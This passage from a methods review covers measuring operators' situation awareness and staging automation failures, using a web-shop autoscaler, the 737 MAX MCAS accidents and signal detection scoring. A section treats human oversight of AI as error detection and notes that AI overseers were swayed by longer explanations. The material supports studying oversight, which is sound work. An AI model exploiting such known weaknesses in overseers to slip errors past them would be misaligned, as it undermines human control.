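People can look at something without understanding it, though. Drivers sometimes hit things they were looking straight at, and an operator can stare at "load is 40%" without realising that the number is stale. Moens and colleagues conclude that eye tracking captures only level 1. They also summarise *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, in which Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant alongside eye tracking. Only four found a significant correlation with any eye measure. Where people looked and for how long was related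 to direct measures of awareness, but blink rate and pupil size were not.

### Predicting awareness from the body

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to estimate all three levels of situation awareness from sensor data. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT.) Thirty-one participants ran a simplified cockpit task for 24 minutes while sensors recorded their eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, and measured their brain activity in two ways. The simulation froze 12 times at unpredictable moments. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six per level, from a bank of 91. Smith and colleagues then fitted linear models to predict the scores from the signals, and tested the models on observations that were not used in the fitting.

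They report Q², the share of variation in new scores that a model predicts. A Q² of 0 means the model predicts no better than guessing the average every time.

| Score | Q² |
|---|---|
| Level 1 (perception) | 0.14 |
| Level 2 (comprehension) | 0.00 |
| Level 3 (projection) | 0.26 |
| All levels together | 0.36 |

The models did better than ones trained on shuffled scores, so the signals contain some information about awareness. But their predictions of comprehension, which an operator needs to recognise a stale reading, were no better than the average. The scores may be partly at fault, since six yes-or-no answers make a noisy target. The method also still depends on freezes, because a model has to be trained on people's answers before it can replace them. At this accuracy, an experimenter testing explanations would do better to ask the questions.

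### How strongly the scores go with performance

An experimenter might accept any of these measures as a substitute for counting caught faults if operators with higher scores reliably performed better. Endsley concluded from a meta-analysis that SAGAT and SPAM were equally predictive of performance, but that SAGAT was much more sensitive, at 94% against 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time questions. Sensitivity here is the percentage of studies in which the measure detected a difference in awareness that the researchers expected, not d′. The 94% comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Across all 152, it was 85.5%.

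The evidence that awareness scores predict performance is more doubtful. Endsley reported average correlations of 0.459 for SAGAT, 0.411 for SPAM and 0.533 for questions at the end of a trial, or about 0.46 overall. She included only correlations that were significant or nearly so, on the grounds that not all awareness is relevant to every performance measure. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) averaged all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers and got 0.29.

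A gap of that kind is almost inevitable. The median study had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant in a one-sided test and about 0.27 to come close. Averaging only the results that reach these thresholds gives a fairly high figure even if the true relationship is weak. Endsley also counted a paper as evidence of prediction if at least one of its correlations was significant. With a true correlation of 0.29, 24 participants and three independent tests, a paper has a 79% chance of being counted. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers tested another 139 relationships without reporting the results in usable detail.

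Endsley's reason for filtering has some merit. Knowing the fuel level should not help a pilot with the radio, and an average over every pairing will understate the relationship in the pairings that matter. But the experimenter has to pick the relevant pairings before seeing the results, because picking them by significance guarantees that awareness will appear to matter.

A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors covered 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, and the average for each measure was about medium or smaller. Individual effects could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which drew on 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. Awareness scores and performance are almost certainly correlated on average. Estimates of the strength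 of that correlation differ, and 0.26 is the better estimate because it does not depend on selecting successful results.

Moens and colleagues nevertheless recommend SAGAT as current best practice, after comparing 38 tools across at least 477 primary studies. They acknowledge that the evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, though these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Evidence on reliability is scarce for every kind of probe. One study of nursing students reported internal consistency for SAGAT between 0.373 and 0.723 (poor to acceptable). The recommendation seems sound as a choice among awareness measures, but none of them is a measure of performance.

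### What a correlation of 0.26 buys

At a correlation of 0.26, awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. If both follow a bell curve, 58% of operators with above-average awareness will also perform above average, compared with 42% of those with below-average awareness. At Endsley's 0.46, the 58% would rise to 65%, still a weak basis for deciding whether a particular operator would catch a fault.

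Suppose an explanation raises awareness scores by half a standard deviation, which many experimenters would consider a good result. Even if we generously assume that the whole correlation is causal, performance would rise by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move the share of faults caught from 50% to about 55%. Over the plausible range of correlations, that share could be anywhere from 47% to 62%, and an experimenter could not tell from the awareness score alone where in that range it falls.

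The correlation is probably weak partly because the scores are noisy. If awareness and performance scores each had a reliability of 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.52. That would support the theory of situation awareness, but an experimenter has only the noisy scores to work with. More queries per operator would reduce the noise in the awareness scores.

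The correlation may also partly reflect general ability, since able people tend to do well on both the questions and the task. Durso and colleagues tested 89 participants on simulated air traffic control and found that adding SAGAT scores to ordinary cognitive tests did not improve the prediction of performance. If ability explains much of the link, an explanation could raise the awareness score without improving performance.

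People may also fail to act on better awareness. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a SAGAT study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness but their mission results stayed disappointing, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics. A web shop operator might likewise know that the servers are overloaded and still not object to the removal. If operators who let the fault stand answered the awareness questions accurately, the designer would examine how they decide whether to object; if they answered wrongly, the designer would examine the display or the explanation. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to present a real fault and record what the operator does about it.

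## Injecting failures into automation on purpose

In a failure-injection trial, the experimenter breaks the automation on purpose and records what the operator does, without asking any questions that could hint at a fault. But the experimenter has to infer what the operator noticed from the operator's actions, and a badly staged fault can make that impossible.

### A trial in the web shop

A 50-minute trial with the jammed sensor could go like this:

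| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | The scaler works correctly. At least once, it cuts six servers to four after a real fall in traffic, with the explanation "load is 40%". |
| 40 | Traffic has dipped again, and six servers are running at 40%. The experimenter jams the sensor. |
| 40–45 | Shoppers return and the true load climbs to 85%. The reading stays at 40%. |
| 45 | The scaler cuts six servers to four, with the explanation "load is 40%". |
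| 46 | Checkout pages are slower than at any time in the first 40 minutes. |
| 50 | The scaler is about to remove another server, and the trial ends. |

The period of correct operation gives the operator a reason to rely on the scaler. It has to include correct removals, because an operator who had never seen a removal might object to the faulty one just because it was new.

The sensor jams at minute 40, but nobody could notice then, because 40% is still the right reading. The fault becomes observable when the operator's screens first show enough evidence to justify an objection. That might be minute 43, when orders are rising but the load reading is not, or minute 46, when the pages slow down. To decide, the experimenter can show a recording to experienced operators, tell them that it contains a fault, and ask when they could first defend an objection. The rule for deciding has to be set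 before the first trial, because an objection at minute 44 is a quick detection if the fault became observable at minute 43, but a false alarm if it became observable at minute 46.

Some faults build up gradually. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) opened two normally closed valves in a simulated plant over 20 seconds and then locked them open. The log of such a trial should show when the change started and when it was complete.

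The time limit is necessary because almost everyone notices eventually, if only when the shop stops taking orders. Five minutes after the faulty removal is a sensible limit here, because the scaler then removes another server. The record should cover the whole session, including objections to sound removals, screens the operator opened and messages to colleagues. (How to score latencies and false alarms is the subject of the next section.)

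Operators' actions can also change the planned failure. If an operator adds a seventh server at minute 39, the scaler will keep five servers instead of four (7 × 40/60 is 4.67, which rounds up), and the fault will be milder than planned. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson, in Garland and Endsley, describe the same problem in flight simulators, where a staged near-collision never happens if the pilot flies more slowly than expected. Their software positions the other aircraft relative to the pilot's own and triggers events on cues instead of at fixed times. It could still produce the planned situations when a pilot missed a turn, and failed only at the limits of the aircraft's performance. In the shop, the program could wait until six servers are running with the scaler switched on, jam the sensor, and then adjust the traffic so that everyone faces the same overload.

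### Events that only an aware operator acts on

The experimenter stages a believable event that requires a clear action from anyone who has understood it, and takes that action as evidence of awareness. Pritchett and colleagues call the action a testable response. The method works best where the profession already has a rule about what to do, because a failure to act is then hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

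They illustrate the method with a study by Midkiff and Hansman, in which two-pilot airline crews met nine staged situations during a three-leg flight in a NASA simulator. The clues were in radio calls the crews could overhear between controllers and other aircraft. In one situation, the calls suggested that another aircraft was still on the runway the crew was about to land on. A crew that understood this should have broken off the landing at once, but pilots often just questioned the controller or each other. In another, the controller forgot to turn the crew towards the runway, although the aircraft ahead and behind had received the instruction. The crews' behaviour showed that they had noticed, but they took no strong action because they were reluctant to assume that a controller had made a mistake.

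An operator who does nothing may therefore be aware of the fault, so the experimenter should grade responses instead of recording only whether the operator made the right one. In the shop, the strong response is to switch off removals and restore the two servers. Asking a colleague whether the load figure looks odd is a weak response, and restarting the payment service is a mistaken one. Weak responses are useful because they suggest that an operator had doubts but lacked the confidence or authority to act on them.

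An operator can also take the right action without understanding the failure. Someone who reverses every removal will catch all the faulty ones, and their lack of understanding will show only when they reverse sound removals too. An operator who adds servers whenever pages slow down will seem to have noticed the stale reading without having looked at it. Switching off removals is better evidence of understanding, because it suggests that the operator expects the scaler to do more damage.

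Staging an event shows how people respond, which asking them what they would do cannot reliably show. In a simulator study of autopilot modes by Johnson and Pritchett, pilots' reactions often differed from what they later said they would do. Vidulich notes in the same volume that the method's main weakness is its narrow scope. A staged event measures awareness of one thing precisely, but an operator who notices a jammed sensor might still miss a badly set target.

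### The sensor fault that Boeing did not simulate

Boeing tested how pilots responded to a failure of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software in its 737 MAX, but injected the fault in the wrong place. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. If the pilots countered it and the high reading persisted, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

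On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20° higher than the right one. According to the Indonesian investigation, a repair firm had miscalibrated it during refurbishment (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2019). MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its left sensor read 59° higher than the right one, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS worked as designed but acted on false sensor data. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues in the original design.

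The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Boeing's tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing made the simulated tail surface move as MCAS would have. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise a familiar fault and follow the standard procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim.

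The tests did not include a false sensor reading. In a real 737 MAX, a false reading affected MCAS, but it also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The pilots in the accidents had to make sense of all this at once, and did not immediately use the procedure that Boeing expected. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same faulty sensor and handled it better. Their captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The NTSB called for more robust methods of checking assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

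An experimenter could make a similar mistake in the web shop by leaving the sensor alone and ordering the scaler to remove two servers. The dashboard would then show a load of 85% beside a message giving it as 40%, and most operators would spot the contradiction. In the real fault, both figures are 40%. Boeing's shortcut left out confusing symptoms and this one would add a helpful clue, but both would make operators look better at catching the fault than they are. It is safer to break the component that would fail in the real fault and let the simulation produce the consequences.

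### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, used the 737 MAX as one of three aviation cases in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had caused confusion by defining automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only breakdowns of the automation itself, which would exclude the MCAS accidents because the fault was in a sensor. The broad definition includes any misconception a person has about the automation, so almost any bad outcome could qualify, and it would be unclear what an experiment had tested.

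The definition of automation failure affects which experiments count as evidence. Critics of one of Skraaning and Jamieson's own simulator studies objected, among other things, that a relief valve rather than the automation had failed. Endsley had other criticisms of the study but thought this kind of failure was representative of real ones.

Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy has three groups of failures that automation causes, and a fourth that they keep separate:

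- **Elementary automation failures:** the automation loses a function because of faulty hardware, a programming error or a loss of power.
- **Systemic automation failures:** the automation runs as designed but works badly with the equipment around it. It might act on false data, or compensate for a failing part and so hide the problem.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns:** the operator cannot follow what the automation is doing, for example because it has changed mode without making this clear.
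- **Human and organisational slips (kept separate):** someone switches the automation off by accident, or has had too little training to use it.

They suspected that most experiments used a sudden, unexplained loss of function. Kanaan and Donmez checked this for driving automation and found a different bias. Of the 93 studies they could classify, 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes and only two involved systemic failures. So experiments on driving, at least, do seem to neglect the kind of failure that brought down the two 737 MAX aircraft.

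The article drew 15 published replies. Endsley objected that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. For example, it classes switching automation off by accident as a human slip, although a badly designed control may have caused it. She also thought Skraaning and Jamieson blamed operators too readily, and she saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. They answered that they had meant to help experimenters write realistic scenarios, not to trace causes or assign blame. They accepted that evidence on people's responses was missing and said they were running simulator experiments to collect it.

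Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes an experiment that bears on the last objection. Teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Two members were participants, and the third was a researcher secretly posing as an intelligent machine. When a display lost its location data, the participants worked around the loss by passing information to each other. When the supposed machine misunderstood them, they repeated their requests and often gave up on the target. Some assumed they were at fault because they thought the machine should know better. This suggests that the kind of failure matters, but the comparison is imperfect because missing data may simply be easier to work around than a teammate who will not cooperate.

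Other respondents questioned whether researchers need a taxonomy. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that one was necessary for progress in safety, but thought it could help people who test systems if it allowed several labels for one failure. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, wanted human-factors researchers to concentrate on what the interface shows the operator, including whether the data are valid. Pritchett pointed out that operators often don't care about the cause at first, because their immediate job is to stabilize the system, usually by switching the automation off.

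Pritchett's point holds in the web shop. An operator who switches off removals and restores the servers has dealt with the emergency, whether the fault was in the sensor or the scaler's arithmetic. The cause matters more to the experimenter, because it determines what evidence appears on the screen and whether the explanation helps anyone find that evidence.

### Faults at each stage, and what the explanation does

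Choosing faults by their place in the loop is more practical for self-adaptive software. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides the work of automation in general into sensing, checking whether the conditions for acting hold, starting a task and carrying it out. Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute can each fail, and the software's goal can also be wrong.

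A fault at any of these points can come with three kinds of explanation. An accurate and revealing explanation gives the true reason for the change and includes a fact that exposes the fault. An explanation can also be accurate but based on false data, so it repeats the software's error. A wrong explanation gives a reason or an action that was not the real one. The example messages below are for the web shop, with a more capable scaler than the one described so far.

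| Fault | What happens | Accurate and revealing | Accurate but built on false data | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensing (Monitor) | The sensor jams at 40%, and the scaler removes two busy servers. | "Load is 40%, unchanged for five minutes" | "Load is 40%" | "Removing two servers for maintenance" |
| Wrong diagnosis (Analyse) | The database is slow. The scaler blames a lack of servers and adds three, which burden the database further. | "Pages are slow, so adding three servers. Server load is 45%" | "Too few servers for current demand" | "Traffic has doubled" |
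| Poor plan (Plan) | The shop needs three more servers. The scaler shuts down all six and starts nine new ones, so the shop goes offline. | "Replacing all servers. New ones take four minutes to start" | "Replacing all servers. New ones start instantly" | "Adding three servers to the existing six" |
| Failed execution (Execute) | The scaler sends shoppers to three new servers that have not started, and their orders fail. | "Three servers added. None has responded yet" | "Three servers added and ready" | "No change made" |
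| Wrong goal | Someone has set the target load to 95% instead of 60%. With six servers at 60%, the scaler removes two, and the rest run at 90%. | "Four servers will meet the target of 95%" | "Four servers will meet the shop's target" | "Traffic has fallen" |

In the last row, the scaler's arithmetic is correct (6 × 60/95 is 3.8, which rounds up to four), so the revealing message helps only operators who know that the target should be 60%. Whether an explanation is revealing therefore depends partly on the reader, and the experimenter should test the messages on people with the same training as the participants.

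The choice of cells can decide the experiment's result. Some messages almost reveal the answer, so a trial that used only those would make explanations look very effective, while a trial that used only messages built on false data might make explanations look useless or harmful. The experimenter should include both kinds and report their results separately. An overall average would be meaningful only if the trial used each cell about as often as it occurs in real work, and that frequency is usually unknown.

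Accident records give a rough idea of which automation problems are common in aviation. Endsley reviewed 26 automation-related accidents and incidents and found that 8% involved false inputs, while 61% involved complex logic that did not do what people expected or what the situation required. A jammed sensor is therefore not a typical fault, but it is worth including because an accurate explanation is most likely to mislead in that case.

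MCAS gave its pilots no explanation. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe note that the flight crew manual left the system out, and argue that showing pilots how it worked could have helped them tremendously. How much it would have helped surely depends on the message. "Angle too steep, lowering the nose" would have told the pilots which system was acting, but it would also have given them a reason to let it continue. Adding that the two sensors disagreed by 20° would have exposed the fault. Even the raw angle reading might have been enough for a pilot with time to think. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that an aircraft that climbs and accelerates normally is not stalling, so a person watching the signal would have concluded that the sensor was broken.

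Adams and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories combined faults and displays in a similar way. Two licensed nuclear operators, working as one crew, dealt with two kinds of coolant leak in a simulator. The displays showed the leak in some trials and falsely showed normal conditions in others. The researchers added other malfunctions so that the crew would not learn to expect the same two leaks. The crew kept the reactor core cooled every time, and false displays did not significantly affect their ratings of workload or performance.

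This is very little reassurance about false displays. The sample was tiny, and the plant's automatic safety systems also acted during the trials, so the crew's actions may not fully explain the outcome. The trials with true displays came first, when the operators were still struggling to find the right panels. The operators also spent the first day trying to diagnose each problem, but later just followed the written procedures, as they would at work. The comparison would have been much more informative with more practice beforehand and several crews, with the order of the two kinds of display varied between crews.

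### One first failure per person

Once operators have seen one injected fault, they know that faults happen. Endsley made this criticism of Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear study, in which eight crews each worked through four scenarios with a valve stuck open. After the first scenario, the crews were unlikely to be surprised. Supervisors of real software may go months without a serious fault. The first failure a participant sees best imitates that situation, but each participant can have only one first failure.

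Adding more faults can hide the effect of explanations. Suppose 50% of operators without explanations catch the first fault, compared with 70% of those with them. The first fault makes everyone more alert, and both groups then catch 90% of the next three. Over all four faults, the averages are 80% and 85%, so the measured benefit falls from 20 percentage points to five.

If the experimenter counts only the first failure, each participant contributes a single yes or no, and the experiment needs a lot of participants. For detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number needed in each group is approximately

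$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 50% and 70%, the numerator is (1.358 + 0.570)², or about 3.72, and the denominator is 0.04, so the experiment needs about 93 people per group, or 186 in total. With 20 per group, which is more typical of simulator studies, it would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference.

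The number of people needed rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 388 people per group, while telling 50% from 80% takes only 39. Testing more than one kind of explanation also requires more people. Comparing each of two kinds, revealing messages and messages built on false data, against no explanation takes three groups of 93, or 279 people, before any correction for making two comparisons. If everyone faces the same jammed sensor, the result applies only to that fault. Dividing each group among the five faults in the table would leave about 19 people per fault in each group, far too few to show which faults explanations help with.

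A study would normally need fewer participants if each person worked both with and without explanations, but that design can't compare responses to a first failure, because each person experiences only one. The experimenter can instead assign explanations to operators at random and use their responses to the first fault as the main result. The session can then continue with other kinds of faults, mixed with many sound adaptations, to measure how well operators who are already suspicious can tell good changes from bad ones. The two sets of results need separate analyses, because an explanation might help a suspicious operator check the scaler but give an unsuspecting one another reason not to.

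## Scoring detection: hits, false alarms and latency

The log of a failure-injection trial records every adaptation and what the operator did about it. Because an operator who reverses every change will catch every fault, the score has to cover sound adaptations as well as faulty ones, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Operator objects | Operator lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty adaptation | Hit | Miss |
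| Sound adaptation | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty adaptations that the operator objects to, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound adaptations that the operator objects to. The time limit for objecting should be the same after sound and faulty adaptations, because a longer window leaves more time for false alarms.

### From two rates to d′ and c

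Signal detection theory treats the operator's evidence as noisy. Faulty removals look worse than sound ones on average, but pages sometimes slow down for an unrelated reason after a sound removal, and a faulty removal can look harmless for a while. The theory represents how wrong each adaptation looks as a number drawn from one of two bell curves with the same spread, one for sound adaptations and one for faulty ones. The operator objects whenever the number is above a personal threshold.

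Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the operator can't tell faulty from sound at all. The criterion (c) is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks, and a positive value means that the operator leans towards letting adaptations stand. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

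$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose an operator objects to 60% of faulty adaptations and 10% of sound ones. Since 10% of the sound curve lies above the threshold, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the sound peak. Since 60% of the faulty curve lies above the threshold, the threshold is 0.25 standard deviations below the faulty peak. The distance between the peaks, d′, is therefore 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. The midpoint between the peaks is 0.77 above the sound peak, so the threshold's distance above the midpoint, c, is 1.28 − 0.77 = 0.51.

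### How accuracy can rise while more faults slip through

In this constructed example, operators judge 20 faulty and 80 sound adaptations in each condition.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) |
| False alarms, out of 80 | 8 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 85 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but missed faults rise from eight to 11. Sensitivity barely changes, so the explanations did not make operators more discerning. The criterion rises by 0.37, meaning operators needed more evidence before they objected. An experimenter would expect this pattern if the explanations only made operators more trusting.

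Overall accuracy hides the increase in missed faults because sound adaptations outnumber faulty ones four to one, so the four false alarms avoided with explanations outweigh the three extra misses. If half the adaptations were faulty, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give 75% accuracy without explanations and 70% with them. Accuracy would be equal in the two conditions if a quarter were faulty.

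If an explanation instead produced 15 hits and four false alarms, sensitivity would rise to 2.32 while the criterion stayed at about 0.49. Operators would be catching more faults because they recognised them better. A change in the criterion alone can still be useful or harmful, depending on how serious misses and needless overrides are.

The example also has too few decisions to show whether the conditions differ. With 100 independent decisions per condition, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.0 for the difference in d′ and ±0.5 for the difference in c, so the 0.37 shift in c could be due to chance. Ten times as many decisions at the same hit and false-alarm rates would reduce the margins to roughly ±0.3 and ±0.16. The shift in c would then be clear, but a modest change in d′ could still go undetected.

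### Human oversight as a signal-detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. It argues that oversight can't be effective unless people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and that researchers should study sensitivity and response bias separately.

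Separating sensitivity from the criterion matters because they call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, so remedies aimed at sensitivity would fail. In the web shop, operators with low sensitivity probably need better evidence on the screen or more training. Operators with good sensitivity and a high criterion may only need to hear that objecting is acceptable.

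Experiments have found that the criterion can shift without a significant change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the conditions. But compared with people working alone, those who received a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also received an explanation had one 0.34 lower. People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift.

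A hit in that experiment meant finding a theme, so a lower criterion meant that people were readier to say one was present. The lower criterion does not show that they were readier to object to the AI. Each person also made only ten judgments in training and ten in the test, so d′ is imprecise and the experiment could have missed a real difference in sensitivity.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied Langer and colleagues' approach to ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI. When the advice contradicted their first judgment, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates imply a d′ of only about 0.43. Four of the datasets included explanations, which produced no clear overall pattern in d′ or c.

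The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit, so readers have to check the definition before comparing such studies. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, so their rates give a c of +0.63, which means reluctance to accept advice. If a hit meant rejecting wrong advice, as it does in the web shop, the same behaviour would give −0.63. Some researchers also leave the minus sign out of the formula, which reverses the sign of c.

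More explanation can also shift the criterion the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as overseers. Longer accounts of how another model had checked its work made some overseers reject more correct answers, while they still caught nearly all the errors.

Langer and colleagues' approach works only if the experimenter knows which outputs are errors. They point out that the experimenter must therefore choose a standard of fairness before scoring how well people detect unfairness. Faulty adaptations raise the same problem in a milder form. Cutting from six servers to four when four can't carry the traffic is plainly faulty, but cutting to five might save money and make pages slightly slower. Operators who disagree with the experimenter about that trade-off will seem insensitive to faults when they only have different priorities.

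The approach also needs separate events to score. An operator can object to a message that a server is being removed, but no message appears when the system fails to add one. To score such omissions, the experimenter would have to divide the session into intervals, and the results would depend partly on the length of the intervals. Gaube and colleagues note that signs of trouble in AI systems may drift over time or emerge only in aggregate, which makes it even harder to identify which decision the overseer should have caught.

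A low d′ does not show why detection failed, either. Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring requires the information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the web shop's screens showed no order counts or page speeds, even an excellent operator would have a d′ close to zero.

### Perfect scores, few faults and repeated decisions

An operator who catches every fault has a hit rate of 1, but *z*(1) is infinite and *z*(0) is negative infinity. One common remedy replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of adaptations used to calculate that rate. The log-linear rule instead adds 0.5 to each operator's number of hits and number of false alarms, and 1 to each of the totals of faulty and sound adaptations, even when neither rate is 0 or 1.

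Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of settings. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimates were always below the true d′. The other rule could err in either direction, sometimes by a large amount. For example, its average estimate was 0.56 when the true d′ was 1 and the observer said yes to nearly everything over 100 trials.

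But the log-linear rule can overstate d′ when sound adaptations far outnumber faulty ones. An operator who never objects to any of the 100 adaptations in the example has shown no ability to discriminate, yet the corrected rates of 0.5/21 (2.4%) for hits and 0.5/81 (0.6%) for false alarms give a d′ of 0.52. An explanation that made every operator accept every adaptation would therefore appear to leave them some ability to tell faulty adaptations from sound ones. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0. A more general fix is to make the additions proportional to the numbers of faulty and sound adaptations. This adds 0.2 to the hits and 0.4 to the number of faulty adaptations, and 0.8 to the false alarms and 1.6 to the number of sound ones. Both corrected rates are then 0.98%, and d′ is 0.

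No correction can make up for very few faults. With five per operator, the hit rate can take only six values, so one lucky detection changes d′ a lot. Pooling all operators' decisions gives smoother rates but distorts d′ if operators have different criteria. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes two imaginary people with a d′ of about 2. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Averaging their rates gives 91% and 33%, for a d′ of 1.78, which is lower than either person's.

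A better method is to fit one model to all the individual decisions:

$$z\big(P(\text{object})\big) = a + b\,(\text{faulty}) + e\,(\text{explained}) + g\,(\text{faulty} \times \text{explained})$$

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The change in d′ due to explanations is *g*, and the change in c is −(*e* + *g*/2). In the worked example, *e* is −0.36 and *g* is −0.02, which reproduces the criterion's 0.37 rise. The experimenter then adds terms that let operators differ in sensitivity and criterion, and let some faults be harder to spot than others. These terms account for repeated decisions by the same person and allow operators with perfect scores to stay in the data without individual corrections.

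Asking operators to rate how suspicious each adaptation looks, say from 1 to 6, yields more information per fault than asking for a yes or no. Hautus recommends ratings to avoid most corrections. Ratings also let the experimenter check whether the two bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, a shift in the criterion alone can change d′, so an explanation that only made operators more accepting could seem to have changed their discernment. However, asking for a rating prompts operators to judge adaptations they might otherwise have ignored.

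Estimating an individual's d′ takes several faults, so it measures how well an operator detects faults when already suspicious. For the first failure, the experimenter can compare the share of people in each group who caught it, and use false alarms up to that point to check whether one group was more inclined to object.

### When the clock starts

Researchers do not all measure detection latency over the same interval. For cars that ask the driver to take over, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, and excludes studies that define it differently. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) also accepts times measured from the road event that should prompt the driver to act.

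Software that has not recognised a faulty adaptation does not ask the operator to take over, so latency is measured from the moment the fault becomes observable. If an operator in the web-shop trial objects 46.5 minutes in, the latency is 3.5 minutes if the experimenter starts timing at the rise in orders, but half a minute if timing starts at the slow pages. Logging both times lets other researchers recalculate the latency.

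An explanation can make a fault observable sooner. The message "Load is 40%, unchanged for five minutes" might expose the jammed sensor at minute 45, while operators without the message would see no evidence until pages slow down at minute 46. Latency should be measured from the same event for both groups, because measuring it from when each group's own screens first showed the evidence would leave out the minute the explanation saved.

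Very short latencies need checking too. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a simulator study by Beringer and Harris in which the autopilot tilted the aircraft's nose at 0.2° per second. Pilots first responded between 0.33 and 73.7 seconds later. After 0.33 seconds the nose had moved by less than 0.07°, so the fastest pilot was almost certainly reacting to something else. An experimenter can set a minimum plausible latency in advance and treat any faster response as a coincidence.

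### Noticing before acting

Operators may notice a fault well before they act on it. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore records separately when drivers look back at the road, press the button that switches modes, and consciously take control. In the web shop, the equivalents would be the times of the first look at page speed or order counts after the removal, the first sign of doubt, and the first corrective action. If explanations shortened the time to the first look but not the time to act, operators might be spending longer deciding what to do.

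None of these times marks exactly when the operator noticed the fault. A look may be routine, and an action may come long after the operator became suspicious. The experimenter could ask operators to press a key as soon as anything seems wrong, which is more precise but leads them to expect faults.

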